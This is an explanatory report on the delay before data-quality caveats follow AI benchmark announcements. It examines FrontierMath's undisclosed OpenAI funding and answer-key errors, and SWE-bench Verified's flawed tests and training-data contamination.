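# How long after AI benchmark announcements caveats about data quality appear

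## What a benchmark announcement claims and how the delay of a caveat is measured

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and researchers use to compare models. A company that releases a model usually publishes its benchmark scores the same day, often in a short blog post, and journalists, customers and officials read those scores as a measure of what the model can do. Sometimes a score turns out to be less meaningful than it seemed, for example because the benchmark's answer key contained mistakes or its questions were in the model's training data. A caveat is a public statement of such a limit. It can appear in the announcement itself, within hours or after many months, and it can come from the company or from someone outside it who checked.

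The measured delay of a caveat depends on which dates are chosen as its start and end, and on exactly what the company claimed. A single percentage leaves out much of that claim.

### How a score comes about

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the usual terms. A task is one test with defined inputs and a success criterion, a trial is one attempt at a task, and the grader is the logic that scores the result. For written questions, the grader compares the model's output with an answer key. For programming tasks, it runs a set of software tests. The harness is the software, tools and settings through which the evaluator runs the model on the tasks. So "80% on benchmark X" means that a particular version of a model, run in a particular harness with a certain number of attempts per task, matched the answer key on 80% of the tasks.

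A benchmark score depends on how the test is run. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs many benchmarks itself. Its *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair faults in real software, switching the harness alone made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and least generous computing resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Some tasks may also be left out. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for two of its models because of trouble with its infrastructure.

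The number of attempts has the largest effect of all. Suppose a model solves each task half the time. With one attempt per task, it scores 50%. If the evaluator allows three attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them works (a measure called pass@3), the expected score is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If all three must work, it is 0.5³, or 12.5%. One-attempt scores also vary by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a one-attempt score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, which is more than many announced improvements.

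A grader can also fail without showing an error. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents. On an airline customer-service test, a general-purpose harness scored 13 points lower than one built for the test on tasks involving the airline's database. The grader ran only when a conversation ended in a certain way, and the general-purpose harness often ended its conversations differently. The grader scored only 51% of that harness's episodes, compared with 98% for the other, and the system recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the ungraded episodes under the benchmark's own rule, the two harnesses tied.

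### From the test run to the public post

A technical paper has room for all this, and so does a system card (some developers call it a model card), a developer's technical document on a model's evaluations and risks. A launch page has room for a table and a caption, and a social-media post has room for a number and perhaps a chart. Most people see the result on the launch page or in the post. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined the launch announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025 and counted 231 different benchmarks. It argues that press releases and company blogs have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the place where developers establish the state of the art. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for researchers, says that people often read such public summaries without the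 paper, so a missing caveat can shape how they see the work.

*Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, a July 2024 essay by the safety researcher Lawrence Chan, gives a small example of how an announcement can lose detail. It examines OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4o, which reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. OpenAI had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step but compared it with rivals that had answered without doing so. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. The caption mentioned the step-by-step prompting but not that the other models had gone without it.

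Readers cannot always find the remaining details further down in the announcement. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 100,000 published results in *Evaluation Cards* and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting that an outsider would need to rerun the test. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, they had reports from both the developer and a third party. The third parties had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the developers none. Some of these gaps may come from the database, which relies on converted logs and scraped leaderboards. They also found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of all pairs, so there is rarely a second score that could raise doubts about the first.

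### Four kinds of caveat

The plainest data-quality problems are wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions, and software tests that reject valid code. They usually emerge in an audit, a systematic check of the tasks and answer key after release. Auditors do not have to read every question. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used odd patterns in models' answers to choose questions for experts to check, and up to 84% of those questions had problems.

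Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains benchmark tasks or solutions. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out.

A third group of caveats concerns what the developer tested. The model behind the score may differ from the one on sale, or it may have run in a more favourable harness than its rivals. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models and found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one it tested.

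Another caveat concerns undisclosed interests and undisclosed access to data. A developer may have paid for the benchmark or seen its questions in advance. Such ties are common. In the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues studied, 43.9% of authors had an industry affiliation and 39.0% an academic one. The caveat arises when readers do not know about the tie. One partial safeguard is a hold-out set, a group of questions that the benchmark's makers keep from the developer so that they can test its model independently.

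Different people are able to find different kinds of problems, and that probably affects the delay more than anyone's diligence does. Anyone with some expertise can spot a wrong answer in a public test. But a funding agreement stays hidden until someone who knows about it discloses it, and the same is mostly true of the contents of a training set.

### What a wrong answer key does to a score

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the answer key is wrong on 100 of them, and a model correctly answers 80% of the questions in each group. The model earns 720 points on the 900 questions with correct keys. It earns almost none on the other 100, because the grader marks its correct answers wrong and its mistakes seldom match the key's. Its score is about 72%, while a model that answered every question correctly would score 90%. If *a* is the model's real accuracy and *ρ* is the share of wrong keys,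 the measured score is roughly *a*(1 − *ρ*), and the highest score a model can get by answering correctly is 1 − *ρ*.

Dividing the measured score by that ceiling gives the real accuracy, so a score of 72% with a ceiling of 90% becomes 80%. Epoch AI makes this kind of correction in its index of model capabilities. It puts the error rate of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, at 43% for the three easier tiers. The ceiling there is 57%, so a raw score of 40% would become about 70%. The division assumes that the model would do as well on the faulty items as on the rest, which is a guess until someone repairs them. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repaired many items in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert-level questions. Eight models gained 7 to 10 points overall, and 30 to 40 points on the items whose question or answer had been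 wrong.

Label errors distort comparisons between models less than the error rate suggests. On the invented test, a second model with a real accuracy of 70% would score 63%, so it would trail the first by 9 points instead of 10 and the ranking would not change. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark on the efficiency of computer code, points out that a wrong label is wrong for every model at once. Treating the errors as independent for each model overstates the uncertainty about the gap between two models by a factor of two to three. However, Zhai and colleagues note that faults clustered in one subject or style of reasoning can favour one family of models over another.

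Contamination raises the score instead. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 questions leaked with their stored answers, 20 of them wrong, and the model reproduces them all. It gets 200 points there and 576 on the rest (80% of the 720 remaining sound questions), for a score of 77.6%. This is closer to the true 80% than the uncontaminated 72% was, because the two defects partly cancel out. If the whole test had leaked, the model would score 100%, above the 90% ceiling for a model that gives only correct answers. Agreement with a wrong key is therefore grounds for suspicion, and *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors, treats it as possible evidence of memorisation.

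### Three dates and three lags

A lag is the number of days from the announcement, which is the first public statement of the result, to one of three later dates. The first is the date of the first outside caveat, the earliest public statement of the limit by someone other than the party that made the claim. The second is the date of the acknowledgement, when that party states the limit itself. The third is the date of the corrected figure, which is a replacement score, dataset or wording.

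An invented developer shows how far they can spread.

| Date | Event | Days from the announcement | Days from the benchmark's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | A university group releases a benchmark | – | 0 |
| 1 March 2026 | The developer announces a score of 72% on it | 0 | 181 |
| 11 March 2026 | An outside chemist posts a list of wrong keys | 10 | 191 |
| 30 April 2026 | The developer adds a note to its launch page | 60 | 241 |
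| 29 June 2026 | The developer publishes a score on the repaired test | 120 | 301 |

The caveat's delay can correctly be given as 10, 60 or 120 days. Readers of the developer's post went without a warning for only 10 days. The right-hand column shows how long the wrong answer keys were in a public test before anyone wrote about them, which was 191 days.

If a second developer announces a score on the same unrepaired test on 1 April, the chemist's list is already 21 days old, so the lag to the first outside caveat is negative. The problem is already public, and the developer either mentions it or leaves it out. This happens in practice. The research organisation FutureHouse published a critical review of Humanity's Last Exam in July 2025, and Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the mentions of that benchmark in the year's launch announcements came afterwards. *The Persistence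 of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) handles the same difficulty by measuring the delay from a paper's retraction or from the moment an editor cited it, whichever is later. By that rule, the first developer in the invented example took 50 days to acknowledge the problem, counting from the chemist's post.

Some corrections may never be published, even after the errors are acknowledged. Liu reported the errors in the agent leaderboard on 3 September 2026, and its maintainers added notes dated 5 October, 32 days later. The archived numbers were still unchanged on 3 November, so the delay before correction could not yet be measured. For FrontierMath, both the acknowledgement and the correction have dates. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that Epoch AI announced on 11 May 2026 that a review had found serious errors, and that the corrected set appeared a month later.

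### Why the known cases give no average

No published study appears to have measured these lags systematically for AI benchmark announcements. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), a survey of academic papers that test language models, measures a different lag, namely how far the tested models trailed the best ones available at the time. The equivalent figure for journal articles is the time from publication to retraction, which *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) puts at a mean of about 918 days across 15,461 retracted articles.

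Well-documented AI cases from 2024 to 2026 involve FrontierMath, the coding tests SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam, Meta's model Llama 4 Maverick, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's announcements of mathematical results. The average of their lags would mean very little, since people know of these cases only because a caveat surfaced. If outsiders caught three of ten flawed announcements, after 5, 10 and 15 days, and the other seven went unnoticed for more than a year, the known cases would average ten days even though most of the flawed announcements had stood for over a year. Fame may skew the average further, because a prominent claim attracts more people willing to check it.

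Retractions show the effect. *Retractions in cancer research* surveyed 571 retracted publications and found that the average time to retraction was 2.3 years for papers from 2005 to 2014, 7.3 years for those from the decade before, and almost 24 years for older ones. The survey could not include a 2010 paper that its journal will retract in 2034, and such omissions alone would make the recent delays look short, though journals may well have become quicker too.

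A sound study would list every announcement in some period, follow each for the same length of time, and keep those without a caveat in the calculation as unfinished observations. The Wikipedia study did this with citations that editors had not yet corrected. It began with papers that journals had already retracted, so every citation in it needed correcting. A study of benchmarks would lack that advantage, because an announcement that has drawn no caveat after two years may have a fault that nobody has found, or no fault at all.

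## FrontierMath: funding, data access and errors disclosed at different times

Epoch AI built FrontierMath with more than 60 mathematicians to test AI models on research-level mathematics. The paper describing it came out on 7 November 2024. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) wrote in *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI's announcement the next day, that a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. Each answer is a definite object, such as a very large whole number or a matrix, so a script can check it and a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing it. None of the six leading models Epoch AI tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved more than 2% of the problems.

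FrontierMath's problems were new and unpublished, so readers could assume that no AI company had seen them. Epoch AI published nothing at launch about whether any company had. Readers also had to assume that the stored answers were mostly right. Epoch AI published an error estimate at launch, but its later audit found about eight times as many errors as estimated.

| Date | What became public | Days from the paper | Days from the o3 announcement |
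|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2024 | The FrontierMath paper, with no mention of OpenAI | 0 | – |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI's score of about 25% for its model o3; a footnote thanking OpenAI in the paper | 43 | 0 |
| By 19 January 2025 | A forum post about the funding; Epoch AI's confirmation that OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions | 73 | 30 |
| By 24 January 2025 | Epoch AI's statement on ownership and access | 78 | 35 |
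| 18 April 2025 | Epoch AI's own score of about 10% for the released o3 | 162 | 119 |
| 17 October 2025 | Known errors in 2% of problems, with 10% as a cautious figure | 344 | 301 |
| 11 May 2026 | Notice that a review had flagged about a third of the problems | 550 | 507 |
| 12 June 2026 | Version 2, with errors addressed in 42% of the problems | 582 | 539 |

The two January dates are the latest possible ones. They come from dated notes on the dispute by bruce, an Effective Altruism Forum user.

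### The funding

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and reported a FrontierMath score of 25.2%, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. On the same day, Epoch AI issued the fifth version of its paper with a new footnote thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI did not explain in the footnote that the support included money or that OpenAI had received the problems.

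Epoch AI knew about the funding throughout the 43-day delay. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* attributes the delay to a contract term that required OpenAI's permission to publicly disclose the company's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. OpenAI therefore controlled the date of the caveat, which appeared the same day OpenAI presented a record score.

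The contract does less to explain why many of the mathematicians did not know that an AI company was sponsoring the work, since, as Epoch AI pointed out, it did not stop Epoch AI from telling them. The January post on the forum LessWrong claimed that the contributors still did not know even after 20 December. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and according to the post, most of them believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the organisation should have pushed harder for openness from the start, especially with the people writing the problems. Epoch AI also promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part.

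The original announcement is still dated 8 November 2024, but Epoch AI later added a note thanking OpenAI and a conflict-of-interest statement to the end. The page's date is therefore not the date of this disclosure. The versions of the paper show the actual order of events.

Epoch AI added the footnote to its paper 43 days after first publishing it, on the same day OpenAI announced o3. Readers of the o3 announcement had to open the revised paper to see the footnote.

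### What OpenAI could see

The footnote did not mention that OpenAI had most of the questions and the answers. This was more important than the funding, because paying for a test creates a conflict of interest, but seeing it can also give the sponsor a head start.

Besiroglu confirmed this in his January reply on LessWrong. He acknowledged that OpenAI had "a large fraction of FrontierMath problems and solutions" and added that the company had verbally agreed with Epoch AI not to train models on them (Meyer, 2025, *'Manipulative and disgraceful'*, Fortune). The fuller statement followed within days. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the statements and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone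 else, so OpenAI's competitors had no comparable access.

An outside post and Epoch AI's confirmation disclosed the data access at most 73 days after the paper, and the full terms came out at most 78 days after it. These disclosures came 30 and 35 days after the o3 announcement. In the month after that announcement, newspapers and researchers discussed the 25% score as a result on problems that no company had seen.

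A developer with access to the problems can raise its model's score by training on them, which the verbal agreement ruled out. It can also use them to choose between versions of the model, without breaking a promise not to train on them. Suppose it has ten versions that would each solve 25% of such problems in the long run, and it tests each on 180 problems. If the results are independent, the scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 3.2 percentage points, and the best of the ten will score about 30% on average, a gain of five points from luck. In practice the gain would be smaller, because all ten versions face the same problems and tend to fail on the same ones.

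An OpenAI researcher, whose remarks bruce collected, denied both. He wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". He said it had downloaded the problems long after finalizing the training data and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the version it would announce. If accurate, his account would resolve both concerns, but outsiders had no way to check it.

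Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic of the industry's claims, told Fortune that the public presentation of o3 had been "manipulative and disgraceful". He asked OpenAI to disclose its arrangements with Epoch AI and whether it had trained on the material directly or indirectly. When Meyer published on 21 January, OpenAI had not answered his question about training. bruce asked what Epoch AI had done to get something stronger than a verbal promise, given that OpenAI owned the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test.

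That test was supposed to rely on a hold-out set. Besiroglu's reply, itself a correction, mentioned a hold-out set that "enables us to independently verify model capabilities", but by 19 January Glazer had pointed out that the set did not exist yet. The later statement describes it as 50 problems in preparation, for which OpenAI would receive the questions without the solutions. Glazer explained, in remarks quoted by Montti in Search Engine Journal, that Epoch AI would draw these problems at random from a larger new batch. They would therefore be about as hard as the rest of the batch, so a model that did much worse on them than on the others would raise suspicion.

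Epoch AI has since published that comparison for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, which also details what OpenAI had access to. By then the benchmark had four tiers of difficulty. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had all 290 unpublished problems and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, the hardest, it had 28 of the 48 unpublished problems and their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20 problems and their solutions.

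| GPT-5.4 Pro | Problems whose solutions OpenAI had | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, the left-hand column should be higher in both rows, but it is higher in one and much lower in the other. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. The groups are small enough to hide a modest advantage, but wholesale memorisation is very unlikely, since the model would then have scored far above 52% on problems whose solutions OpenAI held. These results don't settle what happened with o3, a different model from more than a year earlier.

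### The 25% and the 10%

Epoch AI published its own test of o3 on 18 April 2025, 119 days after OpenAI's announcement. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3* that the released model solved about 10% of the problems. Epoch AI's slowness explains little of the delay, because the public still could not easily use o3 in March.

OpenAI's December results included a lower-bound score that matched what Epoch AI later measured, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. The higher score in those results became the headline, and the public learned from the retest to expect the lower one from the product.

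The o3 model tested in December was a prerelease version. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reported OpenAI's explanation that it had tuned the released model for speed. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI notes that it took no part in OpenAI's tests and gives three other possible reasons for the difference in scores. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or let the model compute for longer on each problem. It also tested o3 on 180 problems from a version dated 26 November 2024, whereas Epoch AI used 290 problems from a version dated 28 February 2025.

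The change of problems cannot account for the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the larger set contains the smaller one, and the same model under the same conditions failed all 110 added problems, it would still have 45 correct answers out of 290, or about 16%. A score of 10% therefore requires a weaker model, a weaker harness or less compute.

A smaller model, o3-mini, is a useful comparison because its scores came with more detail. OpenAI reported that it solved 32% of the problems on the first attempt when it could use Python. Epoch AI, also using its own harness, got 11%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a March 2025 essay by an employee of the European AI Office writing in a personal capacity, described this gap a month before the o3 retest. Glazer replied that OpenAI had given the model drastically longer to reason than ordinary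 users could, and that the model often used the extra time to find and fix its own mistakes. Computing time is therefore a strong candidate to explain the o3 gap as well, though OpenAI did not publish enough about the December test to confirm it.

In Epoch AI's later experiments with GPT-5, reported in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), a tenfold increase in the amount of text the model could process and produce raised its score from 25% to 29%. Allowing 32 attempts per problem (pass@32) raised it from 29% to 46%. Differences in the model's reasoning and in how a developer combines attempts can thus change a FrontierMath score by as much as the 15 points that separated the two o3 results.

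The 25% score was easy to misread even if it was correct. According to the March essay, Glazer, on first hearing the score, expected o3 to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The essay's writer then tried o3-mini, which had a similar FrontierMath score, and could not get it to solve a single recent Olympiad problem. Olympiad problems require proofs, whereas FrontierMath requires only a final answer, and the writer suspected that many of its problems reward calculation more than ideas. This caveat concerns what the benchmark measures, so correcting the answer key or retesting the model would not remove it.

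### From one problem in twenty to two in five

Epoch AI, however, warned of errors on the day it announced FrontierMath. Mathematicians had reviewed every problem before it entered the set. Epoch AI then had a random sample reviewed again, and about 1 problem in 20 had an error that needed correcting. Besiroglu and colleagues compared this rate with that of ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled pictures, and promised more reviewing and rewards for people who found mistakes. The Decoder's *AI benchmark FrontierMath exposes the relativity of measuring artificial intelligence* repeated the 5% figure in its coverage of the launch.

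The estimate was public, but few people were checking it. Epoch AI had released five sample problems with solutions. The writer of the March essay took five minutes to see that a faulty definition made the first one nonsensical as stated. It had been online for four months, and apparently nobody had reported the error. The mathematician who wrote the problem agreed that the formula was wrong, but objected that models seemed to have interpreted the problem as intended. Epoch AI corrected the text. This is the earliest documented outside report of a FrontierMath error, and it came at most 128 days after the paper. Outsiders could not check the hundreds of problems that remained private.

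By October 2025 Epoch AI was giving its launch estimate of the error rate as 7%, counting fatal ambiguities in the question as well as faults in the stored answer or the checking script. It knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious figure. The 2% could fall as Epoch AI fixed known errors, even if most errors were still undiscovered.

In January 2026, Epoch AI found more errors. Its grader had been rejecting correct answers to one Tier 4 problem, and another problem was worded incorrectly. Epoch AI raised the scores of the affected models, including GPT-5.2 Pro. The private set has 48 problems, so each is worth about two percentage points. Epoch AI also corrected the statement of one public sample problem. Several models had been correctly answering the misprinted version.

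On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI added a notice to the benchmark's main page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that contradicted the earlier estimate. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid. It promised new scores after human reviewers had checked the set, and released version 2 on 12 June.

The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the counts:

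| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors | Problems in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 42.7% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38.0% | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42.0% | 338 |

The full review found faults in 147 of 350 problems (135 + 12), or 42%. That is about 30 more than the roughly 117, a third of the total, implied by the first notice. Epoch AI repaired nearly all the faulty problems in the easier tiers but removed 7 of the 19 in Tier 4, perhaps because a research-level question is harder to fix once its answer turns out to be wrong.

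If the true error rate was 42% throughout, the sample review that found errors in 5% of the problems caught only about one error in eight. This figure is rough, because the early problems may have been cleaner than the later ones and the 2026 audit may have applied a stricter standard. Reviewers can count only the errors they notice, and each of these problems could take an expert days to solve. An estimate based on a second reading will therefore be too low unless the second reader solves each problem independently.

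By 2026 AI models could do part of that work. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* describes a similar check on a collection of research-level questions that 49 mathematicians wrote that spring. An AI-assisted review flagged 16 possible faults, after which the organisers revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and removed 3. The authors later corrected four more answers, three of them to the answer that GPT-5.5 Pro had given. Nobody could have checked FrontierMath this way in November 2024, when the best models solved 2% of it. When every model fails a problem, the failures don't show whether the problem is hard or its listed answer is wrong. Epoch AI probably took so long to discover the scale of the errors in large part because earlier models weren't good enough for their answers to cast serious doubt on the answer key.

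### What the repair did to the scores

*The Epoch Brief* (2026), the Epoch AI newsletter that announced version 2, reported that scores rose across the board and model rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

The best way to measure the change is to compare one model's scores on both versions. GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score roughly doubled. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article that draws partly on a secondary leaderboard, gives about 35.4% on the old version and 72.5% on the new one. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts the new score at about 75%.

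The repairs may not explain the whole increase. GPT-5.5's 35.4% on the 48 private problems of the old Tier 4 is 17 correct answers, and its 72.5% on the 41 problems of the new private set is about 30. If it had failed all seven problems that Epoch AI removed, removing them would raise its score only to 17 out of 41, or 41%. The other 13 or so correct answers would have to come from 12 repaired problems. GPT-5.5 would then have solved every repaired problem but only about 59% of those that were sound all along. A lucky run or a change of settings probably contributed, and the leaderboard lists a margin of seven points either way for the new score.

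Small differences between models are similarly uncertain. On Tiers 1–3, the same leaderboard has GPT-5.5 Pro at 87.7% and Fable 5 at 87.0%, a tie within the margin of error, although Epoch AI's newsletter ranks Fable 5 first. The repair did not change the broad order of strong and weak models.

Conclusions about the limits of the models held up less well. In its October 2025 article, Epoch AI reported that models had solved 165 of the 290 Tier 1–3 problems (57%) at least once. It estimated that unlimited further runs would raise this to no more than 70%. Allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time. As a check, it gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and GPT-5 solved none of them.

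A problem with a wrong stored answer would produce exactly that result. After the audit, the ceiling for Tiers 1–3 was about 57%, almost the same as the share that models had already solved. The match does not prove that the models had solved exactly the sound problems, since some may have given the expected answer to a faulty question, as they did with the misprinted sample. But much of what looked like a limit of the models in October 2025 could well have been due to errors in the answer key. Epoch AI had disclosed the error rate it used in this calculation, but that rate was about a quarter of the true one.

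Having two versions also makes old and new scores hard to compare. Developers still quote FrontierMath scores, as OpenAI did on the launch page of GPT-6 Astra, and a percentage given without a version number could now come from either version.

### When the clock starts for problems written later

Many of the errors had existed for less than the 550 days between the paper and the notice of May 2026, because the benchmark was unfinished when Epoch AI announced it. Scientific American reported that Glazer joined the project in September 2024 and moved on to the fourth tier only after testing o4-mini, another OpenAI model, in April 2025. The version dates give a rough estimate of how long the errors had existed, if each version contained the math problems of the one before.

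| Group of problems | Approximate number | Date of the version | Days to the notice of 11 May 2026 | Days to version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set used for OpenAI's o3 score | 180 | 26 November 2024 | 531 | 563 |
| Added to complete Tiers 1–3 | 120 | 28 February 2025 | 437 | 469 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 1 July 2025 | 314 | 346 |

The average lag, weighted by number of problems, is about 470 days to the notice and about 500 days to the repaired set. Nearly half of the problems were not yet in the benchmark when OpenAI announced its 25% score. The changelog groups errors by tier, not by problem date, so it gives no error rate for the 180 problems behind that score.

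## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro: two coding tests recommended and then withdrawn

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro both measure whether a model can repair or extend real software. Anyone can download Verified and the 731 public tasks of Pro, with their tests and reference solutions, whereas outsiders could not see most of FrontierMath's problems. OpenAI helped create Verified in August 2024 and recommended Pro in February 2026, so the announcement in each case is an endorsement of a benchmark, not a score. OpenAI withdrew the first endorsement after 559 days and the second after 135.

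### From a GitHub issue to a graded task

Programmers share code on the website GitHub and report faults in that code as "issues". Someone who fixes an issue submits a pull request, a proposed change that often includes tests of the new behaviour. Each task in the original SWE-bench (2023) is based on a resolved issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests.

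The grader then runs two sets of tests, and the model has to pass every one. The first set failed before the original fix and passed after it, so it checks the repair. The second set passed both before and after, so it checks that the model has not broken anything else.

These tests decide whether a model's fix counts as correct, but programmers wrote them to confirm one particular fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the software library scikit-learn, where a user had reported that a setting called "copy" had no effect. The test requires the repaired code to show a warning that the setting is out of date, in the exact words the developers chose while discussing the pull request. A model that sees only the user's report has almost no chance of matching that wording.

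To screen out such tasks, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3, with 3 the most severe, on two problems: a vague issue description and tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded any task that even one developer rated 2 or 3 on either problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. It chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so for the new benchmark. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new benchmark, up from 16% on the original.

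On the day of release, OpenAI also warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks, which come from public code. The caveat about contamination therefore had no lag, but the caveat about the tests themselves took much longer, partly because the screening looked thorough. Epoch AI was confident that only 5% to 10% of the Verified tasks were flawed, since the projects' maintainers had accepted every fix and three people had checked every task. But a maintainer deciding whether to accept a fix judges whether it works, and has no reason to ask whether its tests would also accept a different fix.

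### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published on 23 February 2026, describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The audit found that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable model or person.

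The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was what OpenAI called narrow tests, which require specific implementation details. One task, from the code checker pylint, is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The original programmer wrote a function named `get_annotation` for this, and the tests import it by that name. The name does not appear in the issue describing the task, so a model can do exactly what the user wanted and still fail because the tests cannot import the function.

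Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for things the task description doesn't mention. For example, a pull request to the mathematics library sympy fixed three separate issues with one function. The task describes only the last issue, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had assorted problems.

Three developers had approved each of these tasks in 2024. The screening discarded about 1,160 others. Even if all of those were faulty, at least 82 of about 1,240 faulty tasks, or 6.6%, got past all three reviewers. If reviewers miss faults independently of one another, each would have missed roughly 40% of them, since 0.4³ is 6.4%. The real proportion was probably higher, because OpenAI knew that it was also discarding some good tasks. To notice that a test is too narrow, a reviewer has to think of a valid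 solution that it would reject, which is hard from reading alone. Reviewers can find such solutions among a capable model's failed attempts.

OpenAI also looked for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the reference solution, and had it prompt three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, over 15 turns to see what they could recall. A judge model rated how much task-specific information they reproduced, and another checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. OpenAI published examples but did not report the share of the 500 tasks for which this happened.

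The two faults interact because a model can pass a flawed test by remembering the real project. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which software version had introduced it. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months.

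### 59.4% of 138 tasks, or 16% of 500

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (27.6%) and found at least 59.4% of those flawed. It had picked the 138 because o3 had trouble with them, so they do not represent the whole benchmark. OpenAI gave both percentages in one sentence but did not multiply them, which would have shown that at least 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, were flawed.

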